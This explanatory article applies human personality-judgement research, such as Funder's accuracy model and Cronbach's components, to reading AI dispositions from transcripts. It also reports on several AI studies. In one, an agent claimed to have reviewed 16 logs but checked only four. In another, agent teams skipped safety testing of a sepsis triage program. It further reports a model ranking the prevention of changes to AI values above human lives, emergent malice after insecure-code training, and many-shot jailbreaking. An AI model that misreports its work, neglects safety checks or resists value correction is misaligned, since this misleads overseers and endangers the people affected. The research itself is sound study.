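# How Accurately Observers Can Infer an AI System's Dispositions from Its Transcripts

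## What it means to read a disposition from a transcript

People who use, test or regulate AI systems often describe them in terms of character, calling one assistant cautious and another flattering. They usually base these descriptions on transcripts, which record what a system wrote and did, including its use of tools and any written reasoning that was kept. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied the same kind of inference between people, which they call personality judgement, and many of their concepts also apply to AI systems.

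Suppose four users, in separate conversations, ask an assistant how to open a padlock without its key. Each user says the padlock is on his own shed. The assistant declines three times and explains the method once. Someone reads the four transcripts and calls the assistant "cautious".

### What a trait word commits the reader to

The reader has seen four replies, but by choosing that word she predicts many others. She expects the assistant to decline or hedge, next month as well as today, when a user asks about doubling a dose of painkillers or getting into a dead relative's email account. The review article *Accurate Personality Judgment* defines traits as patterns of thought, emotion and behaviour that are "relatively consistent over time and across situations". For AI systems, it is safer to define a disposition, or trait, more narrowly as a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in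 certain kinds of circumstances, which leaves open whether any thought or emotion lies behind the behaviour. A reader can learn almost nothing about caution from a thousand transcripts about soup recipes, because the circumstances that call for it never arose. Because a disposition is only a tendency, the one conversation in which the assistant explained the method does not refute the reader's description.

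The same holds for people. *The Person-Situation Debate*, part of a W. W. Norton textbook by the psychologist David Funder, points out that someone who calls a friend conscientious is usually predicting how the friend will act across the situations where conscientiousness matters, rather than on a particular day. The textbook also separates relative from absolute consistency. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but someone who talks more than the other guests at the party will probably also talk more than the other people in the queue. Calling an assistant "cautious" likewise compares it with other assistants. If every assistant on the market declines the padlock question three times in four, the reader learns how assistants generally behave but not how this one differs.

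Four transcripts are also thin evidence. An assistant that declined exactly half of all such requests would still produce three or four refusals in a set of four about 31 per cent of the time, by chance alone. All four conversations concern padlocks, too, so a fifth and sixth would sharpen the estimate for padlocks and leave painkillers where they were. (Whether AI systems have tendencies stable enough to deserve trait words is a separate question.)

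A single refusal does not show that a model is cautious. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Even a consistent pattern of refusals can have a cause other than caution.

A run of refusals within one conversation may reflect a passing state rather than a lasting disposition. Lewis (2014), in *Searching for the Open Book*, a dissertation on what makes some people easier to read than others, separates judgements of fleeting thoughts and feelings from judgements of enduring characteristics. Funder, in *Personality Judgment*, illustrates the difference with a television reporter who asks the survivor of a plane crash how it felt but asks a murderer's colleagues what kind of person he was. In a transcript, the nearest thing to a state is the context set by earlier messages, which ends with the conversation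 whether or not the model has moods. If a user has complained about his neighbour for ten messages before he mentions a padlock, the assistant may refuse for the rest of that conversation and yet readily answer the next user.

A disposition also differs from an ability, because it concerns what a system does when it is able to act. An assistant with no usable knowledge of padlocks might decline in the same polite words as a cautious one. A tester can tell the two apart by asking for the same information in a context that doesn't suggest burglary, such as a practice question for trainee locksmiths. If the assistant still has no answer, ignorance is the better explanation.

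Finally, an instruction may have caused the refusals. A company that builds a product on a model can write a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. If that prompt includes the line "Do not discuss locks", the refusals reflect the company's policy. They may also reflect a tendency to follow instructions, which is a disposition too, but not the one the reader named. Deleting the line and repeating the request would show whether the instruction caused the refusals.

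### Which system is the target

Psychologists call the person being judged the target. The target is rarely in doubt when people judge each other, but it is when they judge an AI system. The reader of the padlock transcripts could be describing the trained model, which is the network after training and before anyone adds a prompt. She could be describing the character the model presents, a named assistant with a certain manner and professed values. Or she could mean the deployed product, which combines the model with a system prompt, tools and often filters.

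The model, the product built on it, and the character it plays can have different dispositions. Suppose a bank and a hardware shop build help desks on the same model, and the bank's declines the padlock question while the shop's answers it. "Cautious" describes the bank's product but not the shop's, and a reader has still learned little about the model they share. Similarly, if a novelist asks the model for a scene with a reckless burglar, a reader who took the burglar's lines as evidence about the assistant would be judging the wrong character.

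A transcript records one particular configuration, so it supports judgements about that configuration more directly than judgements about the model. To judge the model, an observer needs transcripts produced under several different prompts. An observer is a human or model rater who judges the target from its behaviour. A model rater is an AI model that researchers ask to read transcripts and score or describe the target. Both kinds of rater rely on cues, which are features of behaviour, such as a refusal, a warning or a clarifying question, from which an observer may infer a disposition.

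### From cataloguing errors to studying accuracy

From the 1930s to the early 1950s, psychologists directly tested how well people judge one another. In 1938 Estes showed judges film of real people and compared their judgements with those of trained clinicians. After the Second World War, according to Lewis, researchers hoped to find skilled judges of others who would make good commanders. In 1955 Lee Cronbach showed that the usual accuracy scores combined several things, so a judge who knew only what people in general are like could score well without understanding anything about the individual. Most of his colleagues then left the subject, although Cronbach had not concluded that accuracy was impossible to measure.

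Many researchers turned to the process of judgement, which they could study in the laboratory with artificial material. Solomon Asch had already asked people to evaluate lists of trait words that described no real person, so their judgements could not be checked for accuracy. Others built models of how a rational observer would infer traits from acts, and later researchers counted every departure from these models as an error. The best-known example is the "fundamental attribution error", a supposed tendency to overestimate the influence of personality on behaviour and underestimate that of the situation.

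In *Errors and Mistakes*, Funder (1987) objected to the gloomy conclusions people drew from this work. He defined an error as a judgement of a laboratory stimulus that departs from a model of how to judge it, and a mistake as a wrong judgement of something in the real world, such as a person. Vision researchers generally assume that laboratory errors come from mechanisms that work well in ordinary life, and Funder thought the same might be true of social judgement. In any case, he argued, an experiment that demonstrates an error cannot establish how often people make mistakes.

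The distinction applies directly to transcripts. If an experimenter gives readers an invented exchange and they ignore the system prompt, she has found an error. To learn how often readers misjudge actual assistants, she needs real assistants as targets and an outside measure to check the judgements against. Funder's optimism is harder to carry over, because people learned their habits of judgement by dealing with other people, and there is less reason to expect those habits to work on software.

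Research on accuracy revived in the 1980s, helped by David Kenny's Social Relations Model, a statistical method that separates the components Cronbach had found mixed together. This research treated accuracy as what Funder later called "the relation between what is perceived and what is". Researchers still work from this idea. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* assumes that there is in principle a truth about a person's traits and that researchers need several criteria to approximate it.

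### The Realistic Accuracy Model

Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model (1995) describes four stages in reaching a correct judgement of a trait. The person being judged must do something that bears on the trait (relevance). That behaviour must reach the observer (availability), who must notice it (detection) and then interpret and weigh it correctly (utilization).

W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, from the same textbook, uses courage to illustrate the stages. Most people never get the chance to show how brave they are. If someone does run into a burning building to save a family, only people who are there to see it can learn from it. A passer-by who has just broken her glasses may miss the rescue. A passer-by who sees it clearly still has to interpret it as a sign of courage.

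In the padlock case, relevance requires that someone make a borderline request. Availability requires that the full transcript, including any tool use by the assistant, reach the reader. Detection requires the reader to notice the refusal, which may be one sentence in a long and otherwise helpful reply. Utilization fails if the reader mistakes a refusal that the system prompt required for the assistant's own caution.

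A failure at any stage is enough to stop the process, and Letzring (2019), in *The Realistic Accuracy Model*, accordingly treats the stages as both necessary and multiplicative. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that each stage succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Out of 100 cases, the target does something relevant in 80. The record reaches the observer in 80 per cent of those, which leaves 64. She notices the behaviour in about 51 of the 64 and interprets it correctly in about 41:

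0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The 80 per cent figure is illustrative, and each stage's success rate must be measured only among the cases that passed the previous stage. The result also counts only judgements that rest on the evidence. If the observer tosses a coin between "cautious" and "not cautious" in the other 59 cases, she will be right in about half of them, bringing her total to roughly 70 in 100. An observer can therefore have a fairly good hit rate even when the process works less than half the time.

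Multiplication also affects which improvements raise accuracy most. If availability drops to 0.2, perhaps because the company keeps only a fraction of its transcripts, and the other three stages stay at 0.8, the product falls to about 0.10. Training the reader to interpret perfectly would raise it only to 0.13, whereas restoring the missing transcripts would bring it back to 0.41. Efforts to improve judgement have traditionally concentrated on better reasoning, as the W. W. Norton textbook notes, but better reasoning improves only utilization.

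Psychologists use the term "moderator" for a variable that makes accurate judgement more or less likely. Funder's model has four moderators, and each acts through one or more of the model's stages. One is the good judge, an observer who is better at detecting and utilizing cues. Early researchers had trouble finding good judges, because someone who judged one trait well often did poorly with another trait or in another context.

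A good target behaves in line with its traits in many situations, which helps with relevance and availability. The quality of the target may matter more than the skill of the judge. In a study with 380 participants, Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz estimated that accuracy varied more between targets (a spread of .20) than between judges (.04).

A trait is easier to judge when it shows often and openly. For example, acquaintances agree more about whether someone is talkative than about whether he tends to worry.

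Good information means enough behaviour of the right kind. Melinda Blackman and Funder had judges watch between one and six five-minute videotaped conversations and then describe one of the people in them. As viewing time increased from 5 to 30 minutes, the correlation between the judges' descriptions and people's self-descriptions rose from .21 to .27, while agreement among the judges rose only from .24 to .26. The textbook's explanation is that first impressions draw on stereotypes that the judges share, so they can agree early and still be largely wrong. Two readers who have each read one transcript could likewise agree about an assistant and be largely wrong.

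### How to read a correlation

Figures like .21 and .27 are correlation coefficients, written *r*, as are most findings about the accuracy of judgement. Suppose a model rater scores 200 assistants for caution, and testers separately measure how often each one declines borderline requests. To calculate *r*, one converts each caution score and each refusal rate into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its average, multiplies the two numbers for each assistant, and averages the products. The coefficient ranges from −1 to +1, and 0 means that a straight line through the data has no predictive value.

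A correlation describes a set of targets, so nobody can compute one for a single assistant. It also doesn't depend on the overall level of the ratings, so a rater could score every assistant 20 points too high without lowering *r*.

For a sense of scale, the W. W. Norton textbook takes an early study in which undergraduates sat together in small groups for 15 minutes without talking. Their ratings of one another reached correlations above .30 for extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. The textbook then translates *r* = .30 into a hypothetical study of 200 people:

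| | Others rate the person high | Others rate the person low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rates self high | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Person rates self low | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A high-or-low judgement matches the person's own rating 65 times in 100, compared with 50 times for guessing. Each rate in the table is .50 plus half of the correlation *r*, so a correlation of .40 gives 70 matches in 100.

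This rule overstates accuracy for most real judgements. Mõttus points out in *Does a correlation say anything about an individual?* that it works best for variables that naturally have two values, whereas a disposition such as caution comes in degrees. If researchers split two bell-shaped variables at their midpoints, a correlation of .30 puts 59.7 per cent of cases on the same side of both, rather than the 65 per cent given by the rule. Mõttus also simulated dividing the variables into low, medium and high thirds, where guessing succeeds a third of the time. The table below compares his results for the top third with the other two readings. The middle column uses the formula ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

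| *r* | Two natural categories | Split at the midpoint | Top third on one measure, also top third on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 55% | 53% | 37% |
| .20 | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| .30 | 65% | 60% | 46% |
| .40 | 70% | 63% | 50% |
| .50 | 75% | 67% | 55% |
| .60 | 80% | 70% | 60% |

Psychologists have disputed for decades whether a correlation of .30 is large or small. Romero (2025) describes the sceptical argument that personality has only a modest influence on behaviour, because the correlations between them are typically .3 or less. The W. W. Norton textbook counters this argument by comparing those correlations with others of similar size. The correlation between a weather station's elevation and its average daily temperature is −.34. The effects in classic experiments on obedience and on helping strangers, which psychologists often cite as proof of the power of situations, correspond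 to correlations of about .36 to .42 in size.

How useful a rating is depends on what the observer uses it for. A regulator who has to pick 50 out of 200 assistants for closer inspection will do clearly better with ratings that correlate .30 with actual behaviour than by choosing at random. The same ratings are less useful to a buyer assessing a single assistant. If the rater put it in the top third for caution, there is about a 46 per cent chance that it belongs there and about a 22 per cent chance that it belongs in the bottom third. If the rater put it in the middle third, the buyer has learned almost nothing, because at *r* = .30 such an assistant is almost equally likely to belong in any of the three.

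## Whether an AI system has stable dispositions to find

An observer cannot be accurate about a trait that does not exist. If an assistant's refusals depended only on chance and on the wording of each request, calling it "cautious" would be wrong, however carefully the observer had read its transcripts. Psychologists argued for decades about whether people behave consistently enough to justify trait words. They came away with a more exact idea of what a trait is, which researchers can now test on AI models.

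### The dispute over human traits

Theodore Newcomb's 1929 study recorded how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. Each day he noted, for example, how much of the time each boy talked at meals. The average correlation between situations was only about .14. It should have been higher if the boys had differed strongly in general extraversion, because those who talked most at meals would also have been the most sociable elsewhere. According to *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004), the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to become a social psychologist.

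Walter Mischel reviewed this and similar studies in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. He argued that traits were of limited use for predicting behaviour, because their correlations with behaviour seemed to reach a ceiling at about .30. Other psychologists derided this figure as the "personality coefficient", and many inferred that the situation must explain whatever traits did not. Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues reject that inference in *The Power of Personality*, because the effects of situations, including those in the obedience experiments, correspond to correlations of about the same size.

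Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person. Someone may be unusually quiet at one dinner because of a headache and unusually talkative at the next because of good news. Over many occasions such fluctuations tend to cancel out, so averages are more predictable than single acts. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, note that psychologists had been able to calculate this effect since the turn of the century with the Spearman-Brown formula:

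r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here *r* is the average correlation between two single occasions, and *r_k* is the expected correlation between two averages of *k* occasions each. The table shows the formula's results for Newcomb's .14 and Mischel's .30.

| Occasions in each average | Single occasions correlate .14 | Single occasions correlate .30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .14 | .30 |
| 5 | .45 | .68 |
| 10 | .62 | .81 |
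| 20 | .77 | .90 |
| 50 | .89 | .96 |

The top row applies to a reader who has one transcript. With 20 transcripts from varied situations, she could judge the assistant much more accurately, even if it were no more consistent than Newcomb's boys. However, the formula assumes that the occasions are interchangeable samples of the behaviour in question, so 20 conversations about padlocks would not be enough to measure the assistant's caution in general.

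Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, argues that Mischel's critics and supporters were both right, about different things. In the studies he describes, people rated their current behaviour on a scale from 1 to 7 several times a day for a few weeks. The typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people, but people's averages in one week correlated at about .9 with their averages in another. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of behaviours with a stable centre, which predicts a person's average behaviour well but any single act poorly.

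Newer studies have found similar results. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, the week-to-week correlations for average levels of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences were between .93 and .96. How much each person fluctuated was also fairly stable, with correlations of .67 to .82. So two people can have the same average and differ reliably in how much they vary around it.

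This idea fits language models unusually well because a model generates its words partly at random, so its replies to a given prompt literally form a distribution. The centre of that distribution may still shift when the situation changes, and averaging over many situations hides these shifts.

### If-then profiles

Mischel and Shoda compare averaging to the study of climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who looked only at such averages would learn little about why the weather changes and could not forecast it precisely. Mischel and Shoda propose that a person's behavior varies across situations in a stable pattern, which they express as rules of the form "if A, then she does X, but if B, then she does Y". Psychologists call such a pattern an if-then profile.

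An earlier study of college students had suggested the idea. Mischel and Philip Peake observed conscientious behaviour over a semester in places such as the classroom, dormitory and library. Mischel recounts that students who were conscientious in one type of situation were often not in another, but their behaviour within each type was stable over time.

To test the idea, Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright observed children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp, for an average of 167 hours per child over six weeks. They recorded how the children behaved in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or excluded them from an activity. They then compared each child with the other children in the same situation. This removed the situation's effect on children in general, such as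 any tendency to become more aggressive when teased, and left the ways each child differed from the usual pattern.

Finally, the researchers divided each child's record into two separate sets of occasions and correlated the two profiles. If the departures had been random, these correlations would have averaged zero. For the child Mischel and Shoda call Child 9, the correlation for verbal aggression was .89. This child was far more aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, and less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. The correlation for Child 28 was .49. Both correlations are imprecise because each is based on five situations, and the two children serve as examples.

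Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a textbook figure based on the same research, shows two children who were about equally aggressive overall but in very different situations. The same could be true of two AI models. Suppose a tester sends both models the same borderline requests, half as ordinary chat messages and half in the middle of a long automated task, such as tidying a company's files. The table gives the share of requests each model declines.

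| | In chat | During an automated task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Model B | 10% | 90% | 50% |

A reader who sees only chats will call Model A cautious and Model B reckless, while one who sees only automated tasks will conclude the opposite. A third reader, who sees equal numbers of both, will find no difference between the models, and more transcripts in the same proportions will only make her more certain. Her average is correct, but it describes neither model in either situation. If the results are the same next month, both models have stable dispositions, and the accurate description of Model A is "cautious in chat and permissive during automated tasks".

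The average also depends on how people use the models. If 80 per cent of the requests come through chat, Model A declines 74 per cent of them (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10) and Model B declines 26 per cent. If 80 per cent come up during automated tasks, Model A declines 26 per cent and Model B declines 74 per cent. A company that asks which model is more cautious therefore needs to know what share of its own requests will come through chat.

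### Repeating, rewording and changing the task

For an AI model, "stable" can mean three things. Its answers may stay the same when a tester repeats a prompt exactly, rewords it without changing its meaning, or asks the same question during a different task. Exact repetition is a cleaner test for models than for people, because a person remembers the previous occasion, while a model can start each conversation without memory of earlier ones.

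Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, ran something close to all three tests on one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it pairs of countries and asked, for example, which has better vibes, cooler people or a higher life expectancy. Instead of simply repeating the prompt, they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. They also paraphrased the prompt and changed the task for which the model had to choose, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The last column below shows how many significant results to expect by chance when there is no real effect, since a test at the 5 per cent level then gives a false positive about once in 20 comparisons.

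| What the researchers changed | Comparisons with a significant shift | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) | 7.5 |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1.5 |
| Task | 22 of 60 (37%) | 3 |

The temperature result is what chance would produce, and three shifts in 30 is weak evidence that wording matters. The effect of the task is far too large to be due to chance. On this evidence, the model's choices are stable under repetition and rewording but often change with the task.

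How researchers ask questions also affects how stable a model's answers are. Earlier studies gave models personality and opinion questionnaires designed for people, and the results often changed with the order of the questions or the format of the answers. Trhlik and colleagues used choices between two options partly because other researchers had found this method more robust. An unstable questionnaire score may therefore reflect a fault in the questionnaire rather than the absence of a disposition.

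### What is peculiar to one model

Stable answers are not enough to tell models apart, because every model might give the same ones. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, measured how much of the variation in models' answers is peculiar to a particular model. They had 10 models with downloadable weights rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how pleasant, exciting, concrete or moral each word is. Every model rated each word five times, which produced 74.9 million ratings in all. They then divided each rating into parts:

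y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

In this equation, *y_ijk* is the rating of word *i* by model *j* on repetition *k*, and *μ* is the overall average. The term *τ_i* is how far above or below that average the models together rate word *i*. The term *β_j* is how much higher or lower model *j* rates words in general than the other models do. The term *ι_ij* is the remaining effect specific to model *j* and word *i*, and *ε_ijk* is the random variation between repetitions.

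Suppose ratings for excitement average 4.5, and the models together rate "thunder" 1.8 points higher. One model tends to give ratings 0.3 points below the others, so its expected rating for "thunder" is 4.5 + 1.8 − 0.3 = 6.0. If its actual ratings for the word average 7.1, the difference of 1.1 is the model's idiosyncrasy for that word.

On average, such idiosyncrasies accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance, ranging from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for how masculine or feminine a word seemed. In simulated data without idiosyncrasies, the share stayed below 0.033 per cent. Each model's deviations were also related across scales. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other 13, and these predictions explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as predictions from other models' deviations.

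Kriegmair and Wulff's term "Trait" can mislead, because it refers to *τ*, which is what all 10 models share about a word. *τ* accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variance, but that figure measures agreement between the models, not the character of any one of them.

They call *β* "Bias", because a model that gives high numbers to every word has shown a habit of answering rather than a view about the words. For refusals, *β* would instead measure what people usually mean by "cautious", since an assistant that declines more of every kind of borderline request than its competitors has a high *β*. The idiosyncrasy *ι* corresponds to an if-then profile. Models A and B in the example above have the same *β* and opposite values of *ι*.

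The study shows that stable differences between models exist, at least in a very simple task. The models rated isolated words with a single number and had little or no opportunity to reason first. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences would persist in a richer context and whether they predict what a model does.

### How far behaviour moves with the task

The full study by Trhlik and colleagues covered five models, from a small Llama model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more than 1.2 million choices. Each model made the same choices under five conditions: with no stated task, and while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The researchers compared every pair of conditions for every model and every quality of the countries, and the choices shifted significantly in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons. The small Llama model's choices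 shifted least often, in 15 of 60 comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's shifted most often, in 33 of 60.

A second experiment tested models' choices among 50 outcomes, such as saving a life in a certain region, receiving a sum of money or preventing the model's own shutdown. The researchers used each model's choices to estimate its utility for every outcome, a measure of how strongly the model favours it. The broad order hardly changed, and the rankings from any two conditions correlated .96 on average. Rankings within a category changed more, and about 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two conditions.

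The ratio of two utilities works like an exchange rate. If saving one kind of animal has a utility of 4 and saving another has a utility of 2, the model treats saving one of the first as worth saving two of the second. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate among the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. This measure compares the extremes, and random error can only push it up from 1. Two conditions typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

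Some of the shifts matter for safety assessments. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none under the other three conditions. A tester who used only one of these conditions could confidently reach a wrong conclusion about the model.

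The shifts followed the same pattern in all five models, which favoured countries of the Global South more when they wrote a video script and countries of the Global North more when the prompt named no task. This pattern resembles an if-then profile. It also means that a bare question does not reveal a model's "real" preferences, because the absence of a task is itself a condition that affects the answer.

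The preferences that shifted may not be the model's own. A video script requires the model to write in the first person as the user, and a Reddit post calls for the voice of a Reddit contributor, so the model may be predicting what such a writer would choose. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate these two explanations. The distinction matters a great deal to an observer who wants to judge the assistant's character, but makes little difference to one who wants to predict what the model will write.

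The same doubt affects *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which gave a standard human personality questionnaire to four models and two agent systems (programs that let a model plan and act in several steps). Under neutral conditions, the scores barely changed over five repetitions. The researchers then told the models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had gone through one of six life events. After "divorce", GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion score fell by 10.3, on scales with a maximum of 60. AutoGen, an agent system running on the same model, scored nearly 20 points lower on conscientiousness in several of the places. A model has never been married, so it can only answer as a divorced person by imagining one, and the results may reflect its skill at playing a part more than its dispositions. The results are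 also limited to questionnaire answers, and the models tested are now old.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked five Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

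Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than programs built by Mythos Preview alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a program that recommends news articles, where safety meant avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Someone who had seen only one of these tasks would have misjudged which model is most affected by working in a team.

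To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. They explained the gap less well in the news task. The model was given the outcome of each run before it read the transcripts, which may have biased its ratings, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

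An agent that checks its work when alone but does so less in a team may still have the same disposition. Each programmer agent was assigned only one part of the program, and models learn in training to keep to their instructions. When the researchers had the manager make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, Mythos Preview resumed testing and repairing much as it did alone. "Checks its work when it is responsible for the result" describes this behaviour better than "careful" or "careless".

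Similar lapses occur in newer models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to review the work of a team of 16 and checked only four of the 16 logs, but reported on all of them. The study also found that Opus 5.5 often noticed a problem and did not act on it, whereas Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3.1 Pro more often missed the problem, so the same bad outcome can come from different dispositions.

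### A reason to expect some coherence

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, offers an explanation for why a model might have general dispositions even if its behaviour depends heavily on the task. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Much of this text is by or about people, so the model has to learn how different characters speak and act. In post-training, the second stage, developers reward the replies they want, which makes one character, the Assistant, more likely and more detailed. If the theory is right, the Assistant's behaviour should be roughly as consistent as a character's in a novel, and an observer who knows some of its traits can predict what it will do in new situations.

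The best evidence that an AI system has stable dispositions comes from experiments in which narrow training had wide effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people, though nothing in the code mentioned such wishes. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly inserts security holes is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. The same kind of training did not have this effect when the prompts openly asked for insecure code. Another team found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was also active for quotations from morally questionable characters. They could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening this pattern.

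These experiments show that different behaviours can share a cause within a model, as a trait requires, but not that an ordinary assistant behaves consistently across tasks. The theory does not predict this either. According to *The persona selection model*, post-training produces a range of possible Assistants with different probabilities, and the conversation affects which one appears. A user can exploit this by filling a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, until the model complies too. Emotional conversations can also move a model away from its usual character.

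Some inconsistencies do not look like expressions of character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes in its written reasoning, said no in the first line of its answer and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was combining an expectation that the Assistant answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic with an incompatible expectation that it is knowledgeable. They are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour their theory explains, and expect that heavier post-training could make the theory less reliable. An observer can therefore use traits seen in one kind of conversation to form expectations about another, but has to check them against transcripts from the new setting.

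## What counts as an accurate judgement

Researchers check a judgement by comparing it with a measure that psychologists call the criterion. No instrument measures caution or honesty directly, in people or in AI systems, so researchers rely on several imperfect criteria.

### Three criteria for people and a fourth for AI systems

Connelly and Ones, in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, combined the results of studies in which observers had rated more than 44,000 people. They measured accuracy by how well an observer's ratings agreed with other observers' ratings, with the target's self-reports, and with the target's behaviour. These three criteria are now standard in psychology, but a judgement can meet any one of them and still be false.

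Observers can agree because they make the same mistake. In the combined studies, two strangers' ratings of the same people's emotional stability correlated .23 on average, but a stranger's ratings correlated only .08 with people's ratings of themselves. Connelly and Ones suspect that shared stereotypes are part of the reason. If five model raters treat apologies as a sign of caution, they will all rate an assistant as highly cautious when it apologises at length and then explains how to open the padlock.

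Self-other agreement fails as a test of accuracy when the same misleading source influences both the self-report and the observer's rating. Suppose several developers train their assistants, to different degrees, to describe themselves as careful. The assistants with the most of this training claim the most caution in a questionnaire and also begin many replies with "I want to be careful here". A rater who treats that phrase as a sign of caution will produce scores that correlate with the self-reports, even if all the assistants decline the same requests.

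Predicting behaviour is the most demanding of the three, but an observer can predict correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a bank's system prompt forbids the subject of locks. An observer who thinks the underlying model is cautious will correctly predict that the bank's assistant declines questions about padlocks, but only until the bank changes the prompt.

With AI systems, researchers can add a fourth criterion, the planted trait. They give a model a disposition by prompt or by training, such as a tendency to flatter users, and ask observers to find it. They can then check the observers' answers against the trait they planted, which is rarely possible with people. However, a model may ignore an instruction to flatter, and an observer who finds no flattery would then be right but marked wrong. Training can also plant traits the researchers did not intend. For example, models trained to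 write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. Researchers therefore need to test the model's behaviour before they use the planted trait as the right answer.

### Ranking assistants and ranking situations

An observer may be accurate about which of several assistants is the most cautious, or about the situations in which a particular assistant is most cautious. Studies of accuracy often don't distinguish the two. A company choosing an assistant needs the first kind of accuracy, while one deciding where to supervise an assistant it already has needs the second.

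Connelly and Ones make a similar distinction in research on people, between studies that correlate ratings of one trait across many people and studies that correlate ratings of many traits within one person. They included only the first kind, which rank people on a trait, because the two kinds of result mean different things.

An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. The table gives the share of borderline requests that three assistants decline.

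| | Padlocks | Medicines | Email accounts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 10% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Assistant B | 30% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Assistant C | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Average | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

Suppose an observer has never read a transcript from any of the three assistants but knows what assistants are generally like. For every assistant, she predicts rates of 30, 50 and 70 per cent in the three situations. Her predictions put the situations in the right order for each assistant, but they contain no information about which assistant is the most cautious. Her nine predictions correlate .82 with the nine actual rates, so a study that reported only this correlation would make her look like an excellent judge of assistants.

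### Cronbach's four components

Lee Cronbach's criticism of early accuracy research was that it could not tell such an observer from one who understood the individuals. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, divided a judge's average squared error into four parts. Applied to the assistants, the formula is:

average of (y_oi − x_oi)² = (ȳ − x̄)² + average of (y_o − x_o)² + average of (y_i − x_i)² + average of (y′_oi − x′_oi)²

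The predictions are *y* and the actual rates are *x*. The prediction for assistant *o* in situation *i* is *y_oi*, and *ȳ* is the average of all the predictions. The term *y_o* is how far the average prediction for one assistant is above or below *ȳ*, *y_i* is the same for one situation, and *y′_oi* is what remains. The *x* terms are defined in the same way. For example, if the overall refusal rate is 50 per cent, Assistant A is 10 points below it and padlock questions are 20 points below it, the expected rate for Assistant A on padlock questions is 20 per cent. If the actual rate is 10 per cent, the remainder *x′_oi* is −10 points.

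A second observer has studied all three assistants and knows exactly how they differ, but overestimates every rate by 20 points. The table compares the two observers' squared errors.

| Component | What the observer gets wrong | Describes the typical assistant | Knows each assistant, 20 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The overall refusal rate | 0 | 400 |
| Differential elevation | Which assistants refuse more overall | 66.7 | 0 |
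| Stereotype accuracy | Which situations lead to more refusals in general | 0 | 0 |
| Differential accuracy | Where each assistant departs from the general pattern | 66.7 | 0 |
| Total | | 133.3 | 400 |

The observer who knows nothing about the individual assistants has a third of the error of the observer who knows exactly how they differ. Which is the better judge depends on the purpose. The second would be far more useful to a buyer comparing assistants, and the first to someone who needs a rough estimate of how often a typical assistant will refuse.

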